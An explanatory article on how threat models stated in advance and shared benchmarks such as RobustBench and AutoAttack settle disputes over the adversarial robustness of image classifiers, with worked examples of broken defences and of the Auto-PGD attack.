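# How fixed benchmarks and threat models stated in advance settle disputes over adversarial robustness

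## How a claim of robustness is made, attacked and defended

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when an attacker chooses its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign pictures to classes such as "cat" or "airplane". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004 among the early cases. It credits the teams of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio with finding, in 2013, an effective way to fool neural networks. An input designed by an attacker to make a model err is called an adversarial example. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives the standard illustration, in which a small, carefully computed change to a photograph of a panda makes a model classify it as a gibbon with high confidence.

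Researchers proposed dozens of defences against such inputs. Most did not work, but this was hard to prove. Although one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness in principle, a defender could reply that the attack did not count because, say, the attacker had changed the picture too much or had known things that no real attacker would know. Two conventions have since made such objections harder to raise. Defenders state what the attacker may do before anyone attacks, and every defence faces the same strong attacks, with the results on a public leaderboard.

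### What a claim contains

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) includes an example of a complete claim that uses most of the field's vocabulary: 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access.

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, x, and it has a correct label, y. The attacker adds a list of changes, δ, and wins if the model f gives x + δ some label other than y. The rules confine δ to an allowed set, Δ, which ought to be small enough that no change in it alters what the picture really shows. In most of this research Δ is an ℓp ball:

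Δ = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, and p determines how to measure the size of a change. With p = ∞, size means the largest change to any single number in the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 0.031 in the specimen claim is about 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The attacker may change every number in the picture by up to that much at once. With p = 2, size means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

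The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls allow quite different changes, so a model can perform well against attacks in one and badly against attacks in the other. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images, has 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 8/255, the ℓ∞ limit, produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets for the same images. But an attacker who stays within that ℓ2 limit can change a single number by 0.5, which is half its range and about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

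Ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change. For n test pictures:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of pictures i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for all δ in Δ)

A single bad δ is enough to lose a picture.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and every detail of the defence except any random values it generates while running. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Many settings fall in between, depending on how many queries the attacker can make and whether the outputs include probabilities or only a label. Athalye and colleagues complain that researchers have used the same terms for slightly different settings. Since a white-box attacker can do whatever a black-box attacker can, robustness against white-box attacks implies robustness against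 black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular wrong label.

An adversarial example does not have to lie within a ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance of some original. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use a broader definition, under which what matters is that an adversary supplied the input, however closely it resembles an original. In the talk accompanying their own paper, Athalye and colleagues described the broad definition as correct but hard to formalise, and the ball as easy to formalise but incomplete. Most researchers adopted the ball because they could compute with it.

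### Why a failed attack proves so little

For each test image, an attack searches the allowed set for a perturbation δ that changes the model's answer. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on the perturbed image. If it finds none, either no such δ exists or the search missed it, and the failed attack alone does not show which.

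An attack yields only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose an attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 pictures. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound. Lower bounds come from certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change alters the model's answer on a given picture. If a proof succeeds for 350 of the pictures, robust accuracy is at least 35%. Nobody knows whether an allowed change could fool the model on the remaining 250. Croce and colleagues report that certified bounds are often well below the true robust accuracy, especially for models that weren't trained with certification in mind. Certificates also cover only the pictures that have been checked, so they don't guarantee robustness on new ones.

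Robust accuracy cannot be computed exactly by trying every allowed image, because there are too many. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture has 17 allowed values, so the ball around one picture contains more than 10^3700 distinct images. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

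Complexity theory limits what cleverer exact methods can do. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is therefore in one of two states. Fixing all the states makes the network linear and the question easy, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and a naive solver may have to try them all. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Croce and colleagues cite a corresponding result that robust accuracy in an ℓp ball is NP-hard to compute even for single-layer networks. Both results mean that the problem is at least as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method solves such problems in a manageable time in every case.

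This is the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their algorithm could skip most of the splitting in practice, and they used it to prove several properties of the neural networks in a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. But each network had 300 ReLUs, and exact methods have not scaled to image classifiers of useful size.

Athalye and colleagues centre their case on the asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one attack that works, and a defender, who has to show that none exists. A failed attack is evidence about the model only to the extent that the attack was good, and for years the person who chose the attack had usually built the defence too.

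### Gradient masking

Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the model's output. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error, moves the result back into the ball of allowed inputs if it has left, and repeats this tens or thousands of times.

A defence can make this procedure fail without making the model any more robust. Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". Changing a pixel slightly shifts the percentages, which shows the attacker which changes make "cat" more likely. If the same classifier reports only "airplane", a small change has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack stalls at its starting point. But the model still mistakes the same pictures for cats. The attacker can get round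 the defence by training a substitute model that does have gradients, building adversarial examples on that, and trying them on the original, where they very often work.

This is called gradient masking, and a researcher can produce it by accident. It makes the standard attack fail, which raises the reported robust accuracy, and researchers who hope their idea works can mistake this for success.

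### The record

Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that just three papers by Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye showed to be weaker than first reported. One of the three, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), introduced an attack that defeated defensive distillation, a method of smoothing a model's outputs that had looked promising. In another, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten schemes for detecting adversarial inputs, drawn from seven papers, and broke them all. Many failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use.

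The third is a study by Athalye and colleagues of defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine of the defence papers there claimed robustness to a white-box attacker without proving it. Seven of the nine defences depended on masked gradients, and the attackers broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model of the original paper. Leaving aside the adversarial training that some defences added, accuracy fell to zero for four defences, and to 5% and 9% for two others. Defense-GAN, the one partly broken, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. This result deserves more weight than the total of 18, because the attackers tested every unproven white-box defence at the conference and so could not have selected only weak ones.

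Thermometer encoding shows how such a failure came about. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 at ten levels becomes 1111110000. Tiny changes to the pixel usually flip no digit, so the gradient disappears. Its inventors therefore built a special white-box attack for the encoded inputs, trained the model on the adversarial examples it produced, and measured 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. But they also found that adversarial examples from a different model, made with no access to the defence, brought accuracy down to 67%. This meant the white-box attack was not working properly, since it should do at least as well as a black-box one.

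Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. This reduced accuracy to 30%. Plain adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training, keeps about 47% at the same budget without the encoding, so the defence had made the model less robust.

Two of the nine approaches held up. One was adversarial training, and the other was a variant of it whose paper had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only about 16% accuracy at half the budget.

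### How to argue away a break

An author whose defence had fallen had at least five replies available, and some of them were perfectly fair.

One reply to a successful attack was that it changed the image too much. This can be a fair objection, since an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture solid grey, which no classifier can identify. Attackers learned to avoid the objection by keeping their budgets small. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked two defences from a computer-vision conference with a budget of 4/255, stricter than the original papers had used, and still reduced accuracy to 0%. A threat model stated in advance prevents this dispute by fixing ε, the largest change allowed, before anyone attacks the defence.

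The same convention was meant to deal with the complaint that the attacker knew too much, which some defenders did make. One of those two defences was a network that cleans up images before classification. Its developers had written that the attacks they had called "white-box" should really be called "oblivious", meaning that the attacker is unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini replied that the oblivious attacker came from Carlini and Wagner's earlier work, where it served as an extremely weak opponent against which some defences failed anyway, so safety from it had never been worth claiming. After the ICLR study, too, the developers of a defence that rebuilds images from patches suggested privately that it might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the patching was done. That may be true, but it is a different claim from the one in their paper. A threat model that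 lists the attacker's knowledge beforehand makes the difference clear.

A third reply, that the attacker used the wrong distance measure, is often correct. If a paper claims robustness within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, an attack that is small only in ℓ∞ is informative but does not break the claim, under the rule that Carlini and colleagues set out in 2019. Stating the norm and distance in advance requires the attacker to stay within that limit and prevents the defender from changing it after seeing the attack.

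Stating the threat model doesn't prevent an attacker from re-implementing a defence incorrectly. Only four of the nine ICLR defences had complete source code available when Athalye and colleagues did their work, and they spent five times longer rebuilding defences than testing them. For PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean the input, they substituted a newer version of that model because a trained copy was available. An author could have disputed the result on those grounds. The two computer-vision defences were not open to this objection because the attackers used the code and trained models that the defences' authors had released. Common evaluation makes testing the original model the normal arrangement. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the maintainers run the tests themselves on the model that the authors submit.

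Common evaluation was also meant to answer the last reply, that the attack was specially tuned. If one defence has faced a month of expert effort and its rival only an off-the-shelf attack, their scores are a poor guide to which is better. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind RobustBench, runs the same way on every entry and needs no tuning by hand. The complaint about tuning has some force when defences are being compared, but Athalye and colleagues do not accept it as a defence of a broken model. They hold that any evaluation must include an attack built for the defence in question and limited only by the threat model. One ICLR paper, which proposed resizing and padding each image at random, had set aside a stronger attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over random samples of the patterns,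 and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

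## The case for stating the threat model in advance

Most of these replies work only if the defenders haven't specified what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, and that without a threat model a proposed defence is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

A claim that a classifier is "robust to adversarial examples" needs to specify the attacker's budget and level of knowledge if it is to be both possibly true and open to refutation by an attack. Without any limits on the attacker, the claim is false, because the attacker could simply corrupt the network's weights. If the team says it meant only "reasonable" attacks, it can dismiss any successful attack as unreasonable after seeing it. Carlini and colleagues therefore count the threat model as part of the defence.

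They extend the argument to research that has nothing to do with security. Some people attack models to learn how badly the models could fail in an unpredictable environment, and others do it to measure how far machines still fall short of human vision. Readers still can't interpret the numbers these researchers report without knowing which inputs they cover.

### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

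Stating the attacker's goal settles which mistakes count. Goodfellow (2018), in the keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, described the job as defining a game, with a set of moves and a loss function for each player. One player's loss need not be the other's gain. For example, someone trying to get past a face recognition system into a secure building gains nothing if the system mistakes him for a random stranger rather than a person with access. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about malware detectors, whose makers may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

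Carlini and colleagues describe the attacker's capabilities with a measure of difference, D, and a limit, ε. The attacker may change an input x into x′ only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε. D is usually an ℓp distance, but the best choice depends on the task. If the inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, counting how many features the attacker flips may make more sense. With malware, the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still does its damage. Many papers also implicitly assume that the attacker can set the model's inputs directly. This is plausible for pixels, but the author of a malicious program may not know how the detector turns programs into features.

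Once the defender has fixed D and ε, robustness becomes a quantity that someone could in principle compute. Carlini and colleagues give two versions. One is the average worst-case loss within the budget:

E [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E is the average over inputs x with correct labels y. The maximum represents the attacker's best move. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the result is the share of inputs on which the attacker can get a wrong answer, which is one minus robust accuracy.

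The other version needs no budget. It is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error:

E [ min D(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y ]

These two measures can disagree about which model is better. For example, if the smallest successful changes to three pictures are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.13 on model A, and 0.04 each on model B, then model A has the higher average, 0.05 against 0.04. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can succeed on two of the three pictures against model A and none against model B. An author who picked the measure after seeing the results could make either model look better. Carlini and colleagues also allow the median in place of the average, which would favour model B here.

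For real networks, attacks can only estimate these quantities, and a weak attack makes the model look better than it is on both.

Goodfellow lists what a paper should specify about the attacker's knowledge beyond the loose term "black box": whether the attacker knows the task, the learning algorithm, the architecture and the learned parameters, whether he can send test inputs, and whether he then sees probabilities or only a label. Goodfellow also asks who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. His example is text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots. Their designers have to commit to a distortion before anyone trains a network to read it, and networks have been able to read them since 2013. If the defender moves first, as in every white-box threat model, the attacker can adapt to the defence, and Goodfellow considers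 this the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

### Where the scheme came from

Security researchers had worked out most of this long before 2019. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their example. The first is whether the attacker tampers with training or only probes the finished system. The second is whether the attacker targets particular inputs or will accept any error. The third is whether the attacker wants intrusions to go undetected or wants to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. They discussed the attacker's knowledge at length but did not make it an axis.

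*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability under separate headings. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for a version x that minimises the detector's suspicion score g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. Later researchers posed the same problem for images, writing ε for d_max. But Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort. For spam, d_max might be the number of words the attacker can alter before the message stops making sense. For malicious PDF files, they noted that an attacker can add content but can't feasibly remove any.

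They also increased d_max to simulate increasingly strong attackers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, used two hypothetical classifiers to explain why this is useful. The classifier that is more accurate in ordinary use becomes the less accurate one as the attack gets stronger, so a test at a single strength could mislead a buyer. The survey also placed the older axes under the newer headings, with tampering with training under capability and the other two axes under the goal.

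*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) classified attacks on deep networks by four goals and five levels of information available to the attacker. The goals range from reducing the model's confidence to making it give a chosen input a chosen wrong label. The information ranges from a collection of past inputs and outputs to the training data and the whole network. The paper treated knowledge as part of the attacker's capabilities, so the division into goals, knowledge and capabilities was not yet fixed. Papernot later co-wrote the 2019 guidance with Carlini.

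Defenders were therefore slow to use vocabulary that had been available for years. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues still complained that defence papers had not precisely described the abilities and limits of attackers that would matter in practice. The guidance from Carlini and colleagues expected every defender to state a threat model, which had previously been a way of classifying attacks.

The scheme has since become official vocabulary in the United States. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which the attack happens. It lists six capabilities, including "testing data control", which covers altering a picture before the model sees it. It justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case, and calls for evaluating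 defences against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. The document is intended to give other standards a common language, but it is voluntary guidance and does not oblige companies to publish a threat model.

### What each side gives up

The convention works as a bargain, in which the defender gives up secrecy and the attacker gives up the freedom to change the terms.

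Carlini and colleagues base the defender's half on Kerckhoffs' 1883 principle that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Barreno and colleagues had already called this standard practice in 2006. They also justified it on practical grounds, since an attacker who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes to work out the rest. But they thought it might be realistic to hide which features a system uses if it has few deployments.

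Some secrets are still acceptable. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep their keys private, and Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for any secret that serves as a key. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input are acceptable, provided that the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A fixed random vector that the defence adds to every output is not, because an attacker can send an input whose original output he can predict, then subtract that prediction from the output he receives to recover the vector.

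These conditions apply to the suggestion that the patch-based defence from ICLR might do better if its patching stayed secret. Its developers would have to show that they could easily change the patching procedure after a leak, and that nobody could recover it by submitting images.

Attackers must keep to the stated goal, knowledge and limits if they want to call the result a break, but they can search however they choose. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, and they cite a case in which a million steps proved necessary. A limit on queries is more realistic, because the operator of an online service can count queries and cut people off, whereas no one can limit the computing that an attacker does on his own copy of the model.

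If defenders claim that a method improves robustness in general, not just within one particular perturbation ball, Carlini and colleagues advise also testing it on rotated and shifted images, common kinds of corruption and increasing random noise.

### The same model, robust and broken

A two-input model illustrates how much depends on the stated threat model. It computes the score 0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ + b, where b is a constant, and outputs "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if below. For one picture, the score is 0.03.

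An ℓ∞ attacker can change each number by up to t. His best attack lowers x₁ by t and raises x₂ by t, which reduces the score by 0.5t + 0.25t = 0.75t. The score reaches zero when t = 0.03/0.75 = 0.04. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, he can reduce the score by only about 0.024, so the answer is still "cat".

An ℓ2 attacker can change the input only by a limited straight-line distance. The best attack changes each number in proportion to its weight, which lowers the score by √(0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.559 for each unit of distance. The score reaches zero at a distance of 0.03/0.559, or about 0.054. An attacker who uses a full budget of 0.06 lowers x₁ by about 0.054 and raises x₂ by about 0.027, and the model answers "dog". The ℓ∞ rule would have forbidden this attack because the change to x₁ exceeds 0.031.

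On this picture, the same model is robust within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 but not within an ℓ2 distance of 0.06. The claim "the model is robust" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the norm and the distance.

The ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, gives yet another attack. The smallest successful attack now leaves x₂ alone and changes x₁ by 0.06, because each unit of change does the most damage there. An ℓ1 attacker generally makes large changes to a few pixels, which an ℓ∞ rule is meant to prevent.

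This difference mattered in a dispute over a model that Aleksander Mądry's group had built with adversarial training for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The group had invited the public to attack the model by changing any pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which penalises a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2 distance, to build adversarial examples against three undefended networks, and then tested them on the defended one.

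At medium strength, Sharma and Chen's attack fooled the defended model on 94.5% of the 1,000 digits they tested, with an average ℓ1 distance of 34. Projected gradient descent reached 99.9%, but only by spreading changes over the whole picture, with an average ℓ1 distance of 270. Sharma and Chen argued that their examples looked much cleaner and that the contest's limit constrained the attacker unrealistically.

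The elastic-net attack did not break the defense, because Mądry's group had claimed robustness only to changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, and in the successful examples the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.8 or more. Carlini and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen's paper as useful research done deliberately outside the defenders' threat model. Mądry co-wrote that assessment, so he had an interest in it, but Sharma and Chen themselves say they relaxed the contest's constraint.

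They did show that a model can withstand noise of 0.3 per pixel and still fail on digits that have a few drastically altered pixels. Anyone planning to use the model would want to know that. The evidence that people would barely notice the changes is weaker. It consists of sample pictures, and the untargeted ones come from the attack's gentlest setting, at which only 39.9% of the digits fooled the model. At the setting where 94.5% did, the average ℓ1 distance was nearly twice as large.

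Goodfellow's lecture supports the original rule. He left out the 1s and looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits with different labels, and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance. A 4 covered in random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was 4.8 away from the clean version, yet it was still plainly a 4. An ℓ2 limit loose enough to allow that noise would also let an attacker turn some 4s into real 9s, and the model would then be right to change its answer. In ℓ∞ distance, the noise is the smaller change, at 0.3, while turning one digit into another takes at least 0.76. The attack behind Sharma and Chen's 94.5% had an average ℓ2 distance of 4.19, which is more than the distance between that 4 and 9. This does not mean that the attack redrew the digits, because most digits are further from their nearest rival than that pair. But these distances make an ℓ∞ limit a defensible choice for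 this task, so the argument was about which limit to set. Mądry's group had published its limit, so nobody had to argue about whether the model met it.

### When the statement is not enough

A threat model can be clear and still describe an attacker who doesn't exist, so the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) treats realism as a separate question. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to justify their choice of ℓp limit and, if they claim security, to model a realistic adversary. Researchers disagree about whether ℓp limits can ever meet that standard.

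Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. The defence cleans up an input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. They reported that on CIFAR-10, with perturbations up to the usual limit of 8/255, Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes four rounds of attacks on Sabre and repairs to it.

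In the first round, the problem was in the authors' own test code, which replaced the true gradient of the cleaning step with a crude stand-in. This technique had broken thermometer encoding, but Sabre's cleaning step already had a useful gradient, so the replacement only made the attack weaker. Carlini changed one line to restore the real gradient, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero at 8/255. By his account, the authors accepted this result.

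They then added a step that rounds pixel values to 0 or 1 on MNIST and to one decimal place on CIFAR-10. The published paper had not mentioned this step, but they told Carlini that it had always been part of the defence and was too minor to describe. The rounding function's gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere, so an attack that followed it went the wrong way. This time Carlini replaced it with a stand-in gradient, and the attack succeeded on 21% of MNIST digits. Other researchers had reported a 13% success rate against rounding alone in 2017. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded every time, although Carlini had trained the model himself because they could not supply theirs. They replied that CIFAR-10 needed a different adjustment.

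Carlini published his paper on 6 May 2024. On 24 and 27 May the defence's developers released their trained CIFAR-10 model and a revision of about 300 lines. The new code rounded inputs to one of eight levels before passing them to the cleaning network, which made the gradient zero and the defence appear to keep 90% accuracy. Carlini switched off the rounding while he searched for adversarial examples and switched it back on to test them, and accuracy fell to zero the same day.

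On 4 June a fourth version appeared with no rounding at all. The authors told Carlini that this was the code behind the original experiments, although they had earlier said that the rounding was necessary and that they had left it out by accident. He found that the standard attack raised this version's accuracy to 100%, compared with 93% in the published paper, and concluded that it could not be the original code either. Since following the gradient was making the model more accurate, he reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy dropped to 4%, well below chance. He sent the authors his adversarial examples, but they were unwilling to check them.

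This account comes from the attacker. He prints a reply from the authors, but it addresses his criticisms of their evaluation, not the breaks. The last two breaks are still hard to dismiss, because he ran them on a model the authors had trained.

Nobody disputed the budget, so the convention worked to that extent. The remaining disagreements were about things the budget left open, including the meaning of "threat model". Carlini had faulted the authors for not trying attacks that work without gradients, or even random noise. They answered that their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks. Carlini replied that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. The authors had limited the attacker's method, which the 2019 guidance rules out. A defence that withstands only gradient-based attacks provides no security, because any attacker can use another method.

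The paper reported about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any picture grey. When Carlini objected, the authors called the objection theoretically sound but added that it did not guarantee any attack method would find such changes. They thereby conceded more than they perhaps meant to, because if such changes exist, the reported figure is wrong whether or not any test found them.

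The larger problem was that the defence itself kept changing. A threat model published in advance constrains the attacker but leaves the defender free to change the defence. In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues had asked for both a precise threat model and a precise proposal of one specific defence, with code and trained models available. Sabre's developers supplied code, but it went through four versions, and they gave conflicting accounts of which one they had tested.

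*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) had described this kind of repair six years earlier. If someone breaks a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, its inventor can switch to 14 places. The old attack no longer works, but the cipher is as weak as before. The inventor can repeat this with every other rotation, then try other ways of shuffling the alphabet. The failure of the previous attack is therefore no evidence that a patched defence works, and the defence needs a fresh attempt to break it.

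### The checklist

Carlini and colleagues end their guidance with a long checklist for evaluations. It runs from severe flaws, such as having no precise threat model, through common pitfalls to tests that suit only some defences. Many items describe how a sound attack should behave. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and attacks that take many steps should beat attacks that take one. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it does, the search had not finished. If a defence relies on randomness, the attack should succeed once the tester fixes the random values. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty.

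*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls its checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and the first item tells readers not to follow the list mindlessly. The list isn't necessary because some of the strongest defences then known, including Mądry's adversarial training, did not satisfy every item. Several items apply only to certain designs.

The list isn't sufficient because each item was chosen to catch flaws in defences already known to be broken, and its authors expected the common mistakes to change. A defence can also pass a test for the wrong reason. One item is to check that gradient-free attacks do worse than gradient-based ones, since the reverse is a strong sign of gradient masking. But the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 did badly against any defence that used randomness, so a randomised defence could pass this check even if its gradients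 were masked.

The checklist works well for spotting problems. Carlini found seven points on which the Sabre evaluation departed from it, including many-step attacks that did worse than a one-step attack. He also gave the checklist to GPT-4 with screenshots of the Sabre paper, and it identified two impossible results: the accuracy at a budget of 0.5, and a speech model that scored 84% on ordinary recordings but 96% under attack. He had told GPT-4 which paragraph or figure to look at, but its answers still suggest that the conference's reviewers could have caught the problem without running any code. Sabre's developers objected that nobody should use generative models to judge research, and explained the speech result by saying that Sabre also removes noise from ordinary recordings. Neither reply explains why an attack would raise the model's accuracy.

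Carlini and colleagues thought outsiders should keep re-testing defences even if every defender ran every test on the list. They estimated that one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

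## The case for running the same attacks on every defence

Outsiders couldn't keep up with new defences. They managed one re-evaluation for every ten, and each needed an expert. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen set out to automate most of the work. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), they argue that without an independent test of new defences, the field cannot tell good ideas from bad ones. They call the 2019 guidance from Carlini and colleagues seminal, but report that even researchers who tried to follow it misjudged their own defences.

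Croce and Hein attribute this to the lack of a test that worked without adjustment. An attack has settings, such as step size, and values that work against one model can fail against another. A defender who follows the checklist still has to find good values for a new model, and bad ones make the defence look stronger than it is. They also blame a lack of variety in the attacks. Most papers relied on projected gradient descent (PGD) or weaker versions of it, so a defence that happened to disrupt PGD would pass.

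They therefore built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run with the same settings on every model. Two are improved versions of PGD. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, already existed and search for adversarial examples in different ways.

### Two faults in the standard attack

Within an ℓ∞ ball, each step of PGD is:

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

Here xₖ is the picture after k steps, L is the loss the attacker wants to increase, and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each number in the picture, so each moves by the same amount, η. P moves the result back into the ball if it has left.

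PGD's first fault is that its step size, η, stays fixed. Croce and Hein ran PGD with several step sizes, using 100 steps and five restarts each time. Against Mustafa and colleagues' 2019 defence, steps of a tenth of the budget left the model with 17.0% accuracy, while steps of twice the budget left 4.4%. Against Chan and colleagues' 2020 defence, the small steps left 1.9% and the large ones 9.7%. An evaluator who used only one of these sizes would have overestimated the robustness of one of the defences. Extra steps don't reliably help, because the loss usually stops rising after a few.

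The second fault is the usual choice of L, the cross-entropy loss. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient is:

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

Suppose a four-class model gives a picture the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The correct class has a probability of 0.86, and the runner-up has 0.12. The gradient weights the four logits by about −0.14, 0.12, 0.016 and 0.006, so the attack has a direction to follow.

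Multiplying all the logits by 100 keeps the classes in the same order, so the model gives the same answer on every picture and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Neural networks usually run in single-precision arithmetic, which can't represent a number that small, so the computer stores zero for the runner-up and exactly 1 for the correct class. All four weights become zero, and so does the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it would still work with a tiny gradient, but the sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the picture unchanged.

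This happened to a defence that Pang, Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2020, a network trained with a new loss function and without adversarial training. They had noticed that PGD did badly against it with the cross-entropy loss, so they attacked it through their own loss instead and reported 31.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ran the cross-entropy attack and found that accuracy stayed at 90.2%. They then divided the logits by a million, which doesn't change any of the model's predictions, and the same attack cut accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with larger steps. Correcting the logit scale and the step size was enough to remove nearly all of this one model's apparent robustness.

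### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the ball and shortens them when progress slows. The first step size is 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one side of its allowed range to the other. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement, which is known as momentum:

zₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

In these two lines, z is the intermediate picture that ordinary PGD would have produced. If that step would darken a pixel by 8 levels and the previous update brightened it by 4, the pixel becomes 5 levels darker, because 0.75 × (−8) + 0.25 × 4 = −5.

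The algorithm reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 6%. With the usual 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
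2. The step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects a search that is cycling. An attack that raises the loss for four steps and undoes the whole increase on the fifth passes the first test, because 80% of its steps raise the loss, but it never reaches a higher loss than it had already found.

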